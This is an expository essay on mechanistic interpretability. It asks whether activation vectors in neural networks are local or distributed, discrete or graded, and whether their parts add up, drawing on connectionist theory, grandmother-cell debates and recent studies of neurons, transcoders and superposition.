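# Whether Neural Network Internal States Are Discrete or Distributed, and Whether Their Parts Add Up

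## Three separate questions about internal states

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by repeated arithmetic on lists of numbers. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, enters as numbers. The first layer multiplies them by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's result. The list that one layer produces for one input is an *activation vector*, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron, or unit. These vectors are the network's internal states. Anyone with a copy of the network can read them exactly, but researchers disagree about whether an activation vector consists of separate, countable items or is a graded pattern with no natural divisions. They also disagree about whether the parts of a state, however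 one defines them, contribute independently or change one another's effects.

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thinking with small neural networks, held that many units together represent any one thing. Classical cognitive science held instead that the mind works on symbols, much as a computer program does. Large language models have revived the argument because researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer these models, must first decide what to look for. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions, each of which can be answered without settling the other two: whether one unit or many units represent a thing, whether the represented value is all-or-none or comes in degrees, and whether the parts add up.

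### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Suppose that a layer has four neurons and that the word "bank" produces the activation vector (0, 2, 0.5, 1). The numbers have no labels, so the 2 might mark the word as a noun, or it might be part of a pattern that has meaning only as a whole. The four numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space, such as (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives a rough measure of how far the state extends along that direction, which here is 2 + 1 = 3. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the computation, that researchers claim the network represents. Many researchers now look for features along directions instead of in single neurons.

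Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the components that have written to it so far. These components are attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at one position. In a toy example, if the initial vector is (1, 0, 2, 0) and the attention heads add (0, 3, −1, 0), the stream becomes (1, 3, 1, 0). If the MLP then adds (1, −1, 0, 2), the stream becomes (2, 2, 1, 2). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test their methods,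 the vector has 768 entries.

This sum does not show that the parts of a transformer's state are independent. The MLP computed its (1, −1, 0, 2) from the (1, 3, 1, 0) already in the stream, so a different contribution from the attention heads would have led to a different one from the MLP. The final (2, 2, 1, 2) is also equally the sum of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 2), or of infinitely many other pairs, and the rival views of internal states differ over which of these sums, if any, consists of real parts. The formula also omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each component processes it. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by treating the step as approximately linear for a fixed input.

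Whether a single entry is worth studying depends on where it is in the network. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special, and they are said to form a privileged basis. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged, so the stream's third entry, for example, may have no meaning of its own.

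### One unit or many

The simplest scheme gives each entity its own computing element, so that the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a founding text of connectionism.

"Distributed" is harder to define. *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a chapter of a cognitive science textbook on LibreTexts, reports that the philosopher Tim van Gelder examined the term in 1991 and found that connectionists used it in several ways. In the weakest sense, a distributed representation is merely extended, meaning that it takes many units to represent one item. Extended representations resist damage, since losing one unit has little effect, but they are not unique to connectionism. A mental image spread over a region of the cortex is also extended, and it would be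 odd to call that distributed in the connectionist sense. Another sense is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a wide range of cases and the ranges overlap. If one unit responds to anything in the left two-thirds of a scene and another to anything in the right two-thirds, activity in both places the object in the middle third, a more precise location than either unit could give alone.

Van Gelder wanted a stronger definition, based on shared resources. Two contents are *superposed* if the same units, or the same weights, represent both. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had already described the essence of distribution as "multiple contents represented over the same space", so that a single point in the space of possible states represents many contents at once. Superposition comes in degrees, because two contents can share only some of their units, and a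 set of units can hold few contents or many. The textbook's example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that can hold roughly 0.18N distinct memories with N units, or about 18 with 100 units.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, divides the meaning of "distributed" differently, into *composition* and *superposition*. Its examples come from Simon Thorpe, a neuroscientist who in 1989 compared ways neurons might represent coloured shapes. In the examples, four colours and four shapes make sixteen kinds of object, and each neuron is either on or off. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each pair of colour and shape. A second code uses eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so a green square turns on the neuron for green and the neuron for square. Olah calls this composition because two independent features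 together represent the object. A third code uses only four neurons, since four on/off neurons have sixteen possible settings, one for each object. No neuron in this code stands for a colour, a shape or an object. Olah describes it as superposition carried to the maximum.

Olah argues that Thorpe's eight-neuron compositional code and four-neuron dense code follow different strategies that compete for the same neuron states, although they look like stages in a progression from local to distributed. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible states. Ten features that can occur in any combination use all of them, leaving no room for an eleventh. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same ten neurons can distinguish 1,024 items, but later layers have trouble reading such a dense code. A weighted sum of the neurons cannot in general pick out "green" or register two objects at once, and there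 is no sensible state for an object halfway between two others. A compositional code represents fewer features, but later layers can read them easily, and whatever a network learns about green things carries over to green shapes it has never seen. So in Olah's view, anyone who credits "distributed representations" both with generalising well and with holding more features than there are neurons is combining the benefits of two strategies that trade off against each other.

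The two can mix when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any moment. Most combinations of features then never occur, so the states that would have represented them can hold further features. The modern theory of superposition relies on this. In Thorpe's mixed code, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Olah also sets aside a trivial sense of "distributed". If a two-neuron local code is rotated by 45 degrees, the state (1, 0) becomes about (0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now help represent the item even though the geometry is unchanged.

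Van Gelder and Olah use "superposition" to mean different things. In the eight-neuron code, the neuron for green helps to represent green squares, green circles and two other kinds of object, so the code is superposed by van Gelder's test if the objects are the contents. LibreTexts draws the same conclusion about an early connectionist model that represented concepts as sets of features, and adds that plenty of classical models would also pass the test. But if the contents are colours and shapes, each neuron represents exactly one, and the code is not superposed in Olah's sense. Calling a network distributed therefore means little without specifying what is being represented.

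### All-or-none or graded

The four-neuron code is as distributed as a code can be, and its inventory is perfectly discrete. It holds sixteen items with nothing between them, and flipping one neuron takes the state from one object to another. The reverse combination is just as easy to construct: a single neuron whose activation rises smoothly with the brightness of an image is a local code for a continuous quantity. (Every activation in a digital computer is discrete in the sense that it has finitely many digits. Nobody in the dispute means that.)

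A feature can also be discrete in one respect and graded in another. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the JumpReLU version, which Barez and colleagues describe, each direction has its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw value of 0.4 becomes 0, while 0.6 stays 0.6 and 3 stays 3. The feature is therefore either present or absent, but its strength can vary when it is present. A gated variant computes presence and strength along separate paths. Its designers separated them because the standard training method penalises strength, and so records features that are plainly present as weak. This separation is a property of the autoencoder, and it would take further evidence to show that the networks under study also separate presence from strength.

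"The network has a discrete representation of red" could mean that red has its own unit, that red is either on or off, or that red is one item in a countable list and may be represented weakly or strongly. Evidence for the third meaning is quite common, and people sometimes mistake it for evidence of the other two.

### Whether the parts add up

Additivity concerns effects. Take two components of a network, a and b, and one measured output F, such as the probability that a language model assigns to the correct next word. An experimenter runs the network intact, then without a, then without b, then without either. The *interaction term* is

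F(both removed) − F(a removed) − F(b removed) + F(intact).

The interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects, and it is zero when the components are additive. If either component can do the job alone, F stays at 1 when one is removed and drops to 0 when both are, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If the job needs both, removing either one brings F to 0, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. The signs swap when F measures error instead of success. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) measured error in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, and found a pair of weight rows whose joint damage is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

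The answer can depend on the units of F. Here are two invented networks, with the interaction calculated for the probability p of the correct word, its natural logarithm, and its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

| | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both | Interaction: probability | Interaction: logarithm | Interaction: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.81 |
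| Network 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

For the first network, the sum in probabilities is 0.20 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.80 = +0.20, so the components interact on that scale. But each removal halves the probability whether or not the other component is present, which subtracts a constant from the logarithm. The sum in logarithms, −1.61 + 0.92 + 0.92 − 0.22, is therefore zero up to rounding, so the components do not interact on that scale. In the second network, each removal subtracts 0.30 from the probability, so the components interact in logarithms but not in probabilities.

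Other sciences have long faced this difficulty. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* describes it in genetics, where mutations with multiplicative effects on an organism's fitness have additive effects on log-fitness. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* separates statistical interaction, which depends on the chosen model, from biological interaction, in which one factor's action causally depends on another's, and warns against inferring the second from the first. The warning applies equally to neural networks. A nonzero interaction term between two components depends on the measurement scale and on how the components are removed, so a claim about mechanism needs further evidence.

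Interpretability researchers mostly use logits, the raw scores that a language model gives candidate tokens before converting them into probabilities. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in the language model Llama-2, explains the appeal of a logarithmic scale. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% changes the probability by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01, but requires the token's logit to rise by 9.22. A given piece of evidence also adds the same amount on the log-odds scale, whatever the starting probability. These are good reasons for the convention, but they do not make logits the only correct scale for judging whether parts add up.

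Changing the scale of measurement cannot remove every interaction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* notes that a nonlinear rescaling of additive effects creates an interaction, given enough data to detect it, but that no rank-preserving rescaling can remove a reversal, as when a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured a reversal in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with Anna and not Tom, and F was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The experimenters disabled heads by swapping in their activations from a prompt in which no name repeats. Disabling the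 118 heads outside the circuit lowered F by 1.44 on average when the circuit was working, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also disabled. The interaction between the two groups was therefore 2.52 in size, larger than the effect of the 118 heads in the intact model.

Redundancy causes the more common kind of failure to add up. In the same task and model, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports on removing eleven heads that copy the correct name or stand in for those that do. Removing them one at a time lowers F by amounts that sum to 0.67, while removing them together lowers it by 1.30. The effects of removing eleven random heads were roughly additive, so the failure is concentrated among parts that share a job.

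The result also depends on how a part is removed. An experimenter can set the part's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tried both when removing groups of heads in this same task. After accounting for pairwise interactions, the three-way remainder was 0.319 with averages and 0.601 with zeros. Neither figure is wrong, but they measure slightly different things, because the component may never output zero in ordinary use.

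Vaidvanathan and colleagues also proved when the interaction between a component and the rest of the network vanishes. Each contribution is added to the residual stream, so any interaction must come from what later layers do with the sum. The interaction is zero if those layers' response is a straight-line function of the stream, or at least splits into separate functions of the two contributions. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the lengths of the two changes and the curvature of the response. Small interventions therefore look more additive than large ones, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Swapping "she" for "he" can show almost no interaction in a network where a bigger change to the prompt would show a lot.

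### Probes, sparse autoencoders, ablation and steering

Most of the evidence on all three questions comes from four tools. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from activation vectors. High accuracy shows that the information is available in the vectors, but not that the network uses it or even has a feature for it. Olah points out that a linear probe can detect red in the sixteen-neuron local code by adding up the neurons for the red objects, although nothing in the code represents red itself.

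A *sparse autoencoder* is trained to learn a list of directions that reconstruct activation vectors accurately while keeping the total strength of the active directions low. If it succeeds, a sum of a few directions can approximate the state. But the tool can only produce such sums, so its success is weak evidence that the network uses those directions as parts. Barez and colleagues also caution that many extracted features may have no causal role.

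*Ablation* removes a component, usually by replacing its activation with zero or an average, and records what changes. If the behaviour is impaired, it depended on the component under those conditions, but this doesn't show what the component represents. A lack of impairment may mean only that another component took over. LibreTexts describes a similar debate among psychologists in the 1990s. Martha Farah showed that local damage to distributed networks could produce the kind of selective deficits that neurologists had taken as evidence of local functions. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone responded in 2005 by removing the sixteen hidden units of a small network one at a time. They found that the more local a unit's role was, the deeper and more specific the deficit.

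*Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. A suitable vector can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests, and a reliable change shows that the direction causally influences behaviour. It does not show that the network normally represents refusal along that direction alone, since the added vector may shift several features at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts can fail on another.

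## The view that single neurons stand for single things

On the localist view, the natural parts of an activation vector are the neurons. Each neuron stands for one thing, such as a person, a word or a property of an image, and its activation shows how strongly that thing is present. If this held throughout a network, researchers could understand its states by labelling the neurons one at a time. The view comes from neuroscience, where people argued over it for decades before anyone applied it to language models.

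Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, seriously proposed in 1967 that single neurons stand for single things, and he called these cells *gnostic neurons*. The better-known name, *grandmother cell*, began as a joke. Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictitious neurosurgeon who had discovered "mother cells", which responded only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a photograph or in caricature. The surgeon removed several thousand of them from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, which cured him of his obsession with his mother. The surgeon then went on to study grandmother cells. For years afterwards, the term served mainly as a straw man in introductory textbooks.

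This view became harder to dismiss in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients. One neuron fired for photographs of Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry and for her written name, which looks nothing like her face, so the neuron seemed to respond to the person rather than to any visual pattern.

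### What a selective neuron proves

Most neuroscientists still rejected grandmother cells, partly because even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, for a variety of other faces. In *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that this objection misunderstands localist models, which predict weak responses to similar things. In a localist model of reading, for example, the unit for "dog" stands for "dog" alone, but it also becomes slightly active at the word "fog" because the two words share letters.

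What matters for Bowers is whether the activity of one unit can be interpreted by itself. The dense four-neuron code for coloured shapes fails this test, since each neuron is on for eight of the sixteen objects and its activity says almost nothing without the other three. Many recordings from real neurons seem to pass it. Bowers also allowed for many copies of each cell, so the death of one neuron need not erase anybody's grandmother. (Lettvin's surgeon, after all, had to remove thousands.)

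David Plaut and James McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that Bowers had too narrow an idea of distributed codes, some of which are compatible with highly selective neurons. Their main objection was that a localist has to specify which entities get a unit. If there are units for animals, for dogs and for your own dog Fido, seeing Fido turns on all three. The code is then local for categories and distributed for individuals, as with the coloured shapes.

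The recordings also used small sets of pictures, which can make a neuron seem more selective than it is. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and one neuron responds to 50 of them. If the experimenter shows 100 pictures at random, the neuron has about a 39% chance of responding to at least one. If it does, there is a 77% chance that it responds to exactly one. It would then look like a Jennifer Aniston neuron, although 49 other things also make it fire. Quian Quiroga's team took their results as evidence of *sparse* coding, in which each item activates a small share of the cells, and did not claim to have found grandmother cells.

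This neither supports the localist reading nor rules it out. On Bowers's account, the other 49 responses would be compatible with that reading if they were weak and the things that caused them resembled Jennifer Aniston, but strong responses to unrelated things would count against it. It is very hard to find out which is true in a brain, but in an artificial network an experimenter can record every neuron on as many inputs as the computing budget allows.

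### Why some layers favour single neurons

Artificial networks also provide a reason for localism unrelated to brains. An MLP in a transformer multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to produce a much longer hidden vector, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. A second matrix compresses the hidden vector back to the width of the stream. The neurons in this debate are the entries of the hidden vector.

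The simplest common nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the hidden vector (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (2.12, 0.71). Both entries are positive, so the function doesn't change them, and rotating back returns (2, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, they are a privileged basis, unlike the axes of the residual stream.

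A network that represents a feature with a single neuron can switch that feature off below a threshold. If the feature is spread over several neurons, the activation function clips each neuron's share separately, by an amount that depends on what else that neuron represents. This creates some pressure towards one feature per neuron, although the architecture still allows several features to share a neuron. Barez and colleagues therefore claim only that a single neuron can serve as a meaningful feature where the basis is privileged.

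In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of layer matters. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit is fixed at its average value. This set was about a hundred times smaller when the units were entries of the MLP's hidden vector than when they were entries of its compressed output. They suggest this is because the compressed output has no privileged basis. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned directions had used the output entries as the "neurons", so they had tested localism where it was least likely to be true.

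### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Even in hidden layers, many neurons are polysemantic. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening on it must affect the model's behaviour with respect to both. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Three neurons in layer 22 become active when the model predicts the translation of the Russian word for "red". All three also respond to other things, and the researchers found no neuron dedicated to red. Bowers's defence covers weak responses to similar things, so it is of little use here.

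In *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin and colleagues (2024) compared each of 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, with a direction that an algorithm had learned from the same layer's activations. They collected 15,720 responses from 560 people in three experiments. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it, and had to pick which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating set. The choice is easy if the nine strongly activating images share one visible pattern, and guessing would be right half the time.

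Participants did significantly better with the learned directions, especially in the deepest layers. The second experiment drew the two sets of images from similar categories. Otherwise, if all the activating images showed monkeys and none of the others did, participants could succeed by matching animals without noticing the pattern that drives the neuron. The third experiment combined photographs with synthetic images. Colin and colleagues also set the activation of each neuron or direction to zero and found that the classifier's scores depended more on the directions.

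Some of the directions' advantage may come from how Colin and colleagues chose them. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used the algorithm to split the layer's activations on those images into several directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to both wheels and faces, this procedure tends to isolate whichever is more common. The result is still good evidence that many neurons in ResNet50 respond to more than one pattern, because there would have been little to isolate if each neuron responded to only one. It is also much better evidence than the field had before. Colin and colleagues note that an earlier comparison, in a language model, relied on one of its own authors to score 162 features.

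A network can mix unrelated features in one neuron even if its architecture favours keeping them apart. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. However, Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The random weights at the start of training may tie two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it. Such overlaps need not be rare. If each of 100 features started out on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron.

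Given this result, a localist can't assume that a wider layer will have one neuron per feature, and a critic can't infer from a polysemantic neuron that the network had run out of room. The result also suggests that a different kind of training might produce cleaner neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only its most active neurons to stay on. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of how accurately descriptions of neurons, written by people or programs, distinguish text that activates them from text that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The model's score was 43% higher than that of a conventional model that predicts text equally well, so the conventional model must have scored about 0.61. In a manual check of 20 random neurons, each responded to a recognisable concept, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Localism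 can therefore be roughly true of a network built for it, but the conventional model's low score counts against localism about ordinary networks.

### Clean neurons in ordinary language models

Researchers have nevertheless known for years that some ordinary neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length, and Colin and colleagues mention a "Halle Berry" neuron in CLIP, a model that handles both images and text. More recent work has asked whether such neurons are oddities or perform much of the network's computation.

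Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how several language models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct answers when they fixed the other neurons in the middle and late layers at their average activations. They plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers and looked for simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted at least one such rule.

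The criterion for fitting a rule was fairly loose, since the prompts that activated the neuron and those that the rule picked out only had to overlap by 60%. But the rules do predict the effect of removing neurons. Accuracy was about 95% before any were removed. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered it by 29 points on average for prompts to which the rule applied, and by less for other prompts.

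No neuron in this account stands for the answer 158. Suppose that one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180 and another promotes results that end in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, and a few more rules single out 158. The rules are coded locally, in single neurons, while the answers are coded coarsely across several, much as Plaut and McClelland would have expected. Nikankin and colleagues tested the neurons only on arithmetic, so a neuron that cleanly detects results between 150 and 180 may respond to something different in a news article.

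In the verb-agreement task, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 hidden neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and that removing those neurons almost eliminated it. Matching this result took about as many sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had adopted because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. The result depended on a better method of estimating each neuron's influence. With the older method, the neurons had performed somewhat worse.

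They then studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, rescaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

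The individual neurons in these groups support localism less well. According to automatically generated descriptions, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". So the model seems to identify Dallas and Austin by combining neurons that each stand for something broader or different.

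Shabalin and Piotrowski examined *transcoders*, the tool that was supposed to replace neurons. These are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 13 publicly available transcoders, they found many features that were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. These near-copies were rare in early layers, but in the late layers of Gemma models they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

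The copies also seem more likely than the other features to belong to the network under study. A feature that does should appear again when a second transcoder is trained from different random weights. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and a little under half were copies. The researchers then compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. With all the features, the agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was the same with only the copies, and 0.05 with only the other features. The other features may still describe something in the MLP, but they contribute very little to imitating how it computes.

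### What remains of the view

The strict doctrine that each thing has one neuron and each neuron stands for one thing is false of ordinary networks. A weaker claim has become more plausible since 2024: many neurons in the hidden layers of language models, especially the later layers, have a describable meaning *when they are strongly active*. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the texts that activated a neuron most, an automated judge could distinguish one neuron's texts from another's about as well as it could with transcoder features. When they sampled texts from the neuron's whole range, the neurons did noticeably worse. The Jennifer Aniston recordings had the same sampling problem, but those experimenters could not look at the rest of the range. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run a systematic study with human judges, so their result doesn't directly contradict Colin and colleagues,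 who found neurons harder to interpret even from strongly activating images.

The unit that stands for a single thing also has to be smaller than a neuron. In the gated MLPs that recent models use, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and nearly unrelated directions in the input drive the two. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features. Even with this split, some things have no matching neuron. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best-matching unit contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features and for almost none when they were neurons. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons also responded to red alone, which no single neuron did.

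Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments partly test whether the weak, mixed activations are noise that doesn't affect the network's output, as a localist like Bowers could still claim. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero, the model's predictions became much worse, so the weak activations do matter, at least collectively. But when they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the predictions came closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. Much of what the weak activations contribute therefore seems to be recoverable from the strong ones.

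## The view that states are sums of separate features

Many researchers who gave up on single neurons still expected activation vectors to have separate parts, and looked for them along directions instead. On this view, a network has a long, fixed list of directions, one for each feature. The activation vector for any input is the sum of a few of them, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as

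f(x) = Az(x)

where x is the input, f(x) is the activation vector, the columns of the matrix A are the directions, and z(x) is the list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector would be the sum of a tennis direction, a direction for each player, and directions for championship matches, events in England and decisive victories. Every other feature would have strength zero.

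On this account, features are countable but vary in strength, and the code is usually distributed because most feature directions involve many neurons. Only the last step, which combines the features into a state, has to be a sum. Earlier steps, such as working out from the words that a text is about tennis, can take any amount of non-linear computation.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that features are directions. Its weak form is that some features are directions, and its strong form is that all of them are. The equation expresses the strong form, since it describes the vector entirely in terms of feature directions.

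Without further limits, the equation holds for any network, because every possible input could have its own feature and direction, with exactly one feature active at a time. It becomes a substantive claim only if the list of features is far shorter than the list of possible inputs, few features are active at once, and one can recover the features' strengths from the vector.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The paper also cites earlier findings that taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

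### How features share dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues tested in small networks whether training can produce this arrangement. They made up the features themselves, so they knew which ones the networks should represent.

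Each input to these networks is a list of feature strengths. A strength is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector by multiplying it by a matrix W. To rebuild the list, it multiplies the vector by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped), adds a constant to each entry (a *bias*), and applies a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt list, with more weight on features the experimenters labelled important.

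The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only the first is present, at strength 0.8, the stored number is 0.8. Reading it back gives 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. But if both are present, at strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the stored number is their difference, 0.3, and the network reconstructs them as 0.3 and 0.

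Sharing is therefore better when the two features rarely occur together. If they are equally important and each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, the average squared error is about 0.0008 with sharing. It is about 0.016 if the network uses the whole dimension for one feature and always outputs the average for the other. If both features are always present, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.08. Without the ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

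The false reading is an example of *interference*, the effect of one feature's presence on the reading of another. Interference is easier to see with five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the five directions in the trained network formed a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The table gives the readings before the bias and the ReLU, for directions of length 1 and features at full strength.

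| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With feature 1 alone, the ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading, which the trained networks offset with larger weights. With features 1 and 3 together, the network's output is higher for feature 2, which is absent, than for either feature that is present. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs, so this mistake adds little to the network's average error.

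In larger spaces, interference grows with the number of active features. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01, so one active feature barely changes the reading of another. A hundred active features typically change it by about 0.1, because their effects partly cancel. If all hundred effects were in the same direction, they would add up to about 1, as large as the signal from a feature at full strength.

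Training produced superposition. In one experiment with twenty features and five dimensions, a purely linear network always stored the five most important features. The network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first by arranging the less important ones in opposite pairs. With 400 equally important features and thirty dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect these shapes are partly specific to their toy networks, and they say it is very unclear which results carry over to real ones.

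They also suggest that a feature can be thought of as a neuron in an imaginary larger network, where every feature has its own neuron and the original list of strengths gives the neurons' activity. The real network would then be a compressed and slightly noisy version of the imaginary one. This makes the view a descendant of localism, except that the neurons that each represent one feature are in the imaginary network rather than the real one.

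### How many features fit, and how to read them

The pentagon loses information because features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. No method of reading the vector can tell these two inputs apart. In a space with more dimensions, the directions can be arranged so that this does not happen, but a simple method of reading may still fail where a more complex one succeeds.

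Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that the network stores features linearly, as a sum of directions, and that later layers can read them linearly. Linear reading takes the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed *probe direction* for each feature, regardless of what else is active. Non-linear reading can use all the features together, for example by searching for the feature strengths with the smallest total that reproduce the vector when multiplied by their directions and summed.

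Suppose a vector has d dimensions and represents m features, of which at most k are active at once. Older results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that non-linear reading needs d to grow only in proportion to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that linear reading needs many more dimensions if it has to work for every possible combination of k features. At least about k² log(m/k) / log k dimensions are necessary, and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires roughly four times as many dimensions with linear reading, compared with about twice as many with non-linear reading.

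The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k active features push a probe's reading the same way. Each must then contribute less than 1/k of the error the probe can tolerate. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping the overlap below 1/k requires about k² dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that no better arrangement avoids this. They showed that if d is too small, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those push its reading the same way, so an input containing just those k features produces a false reading.

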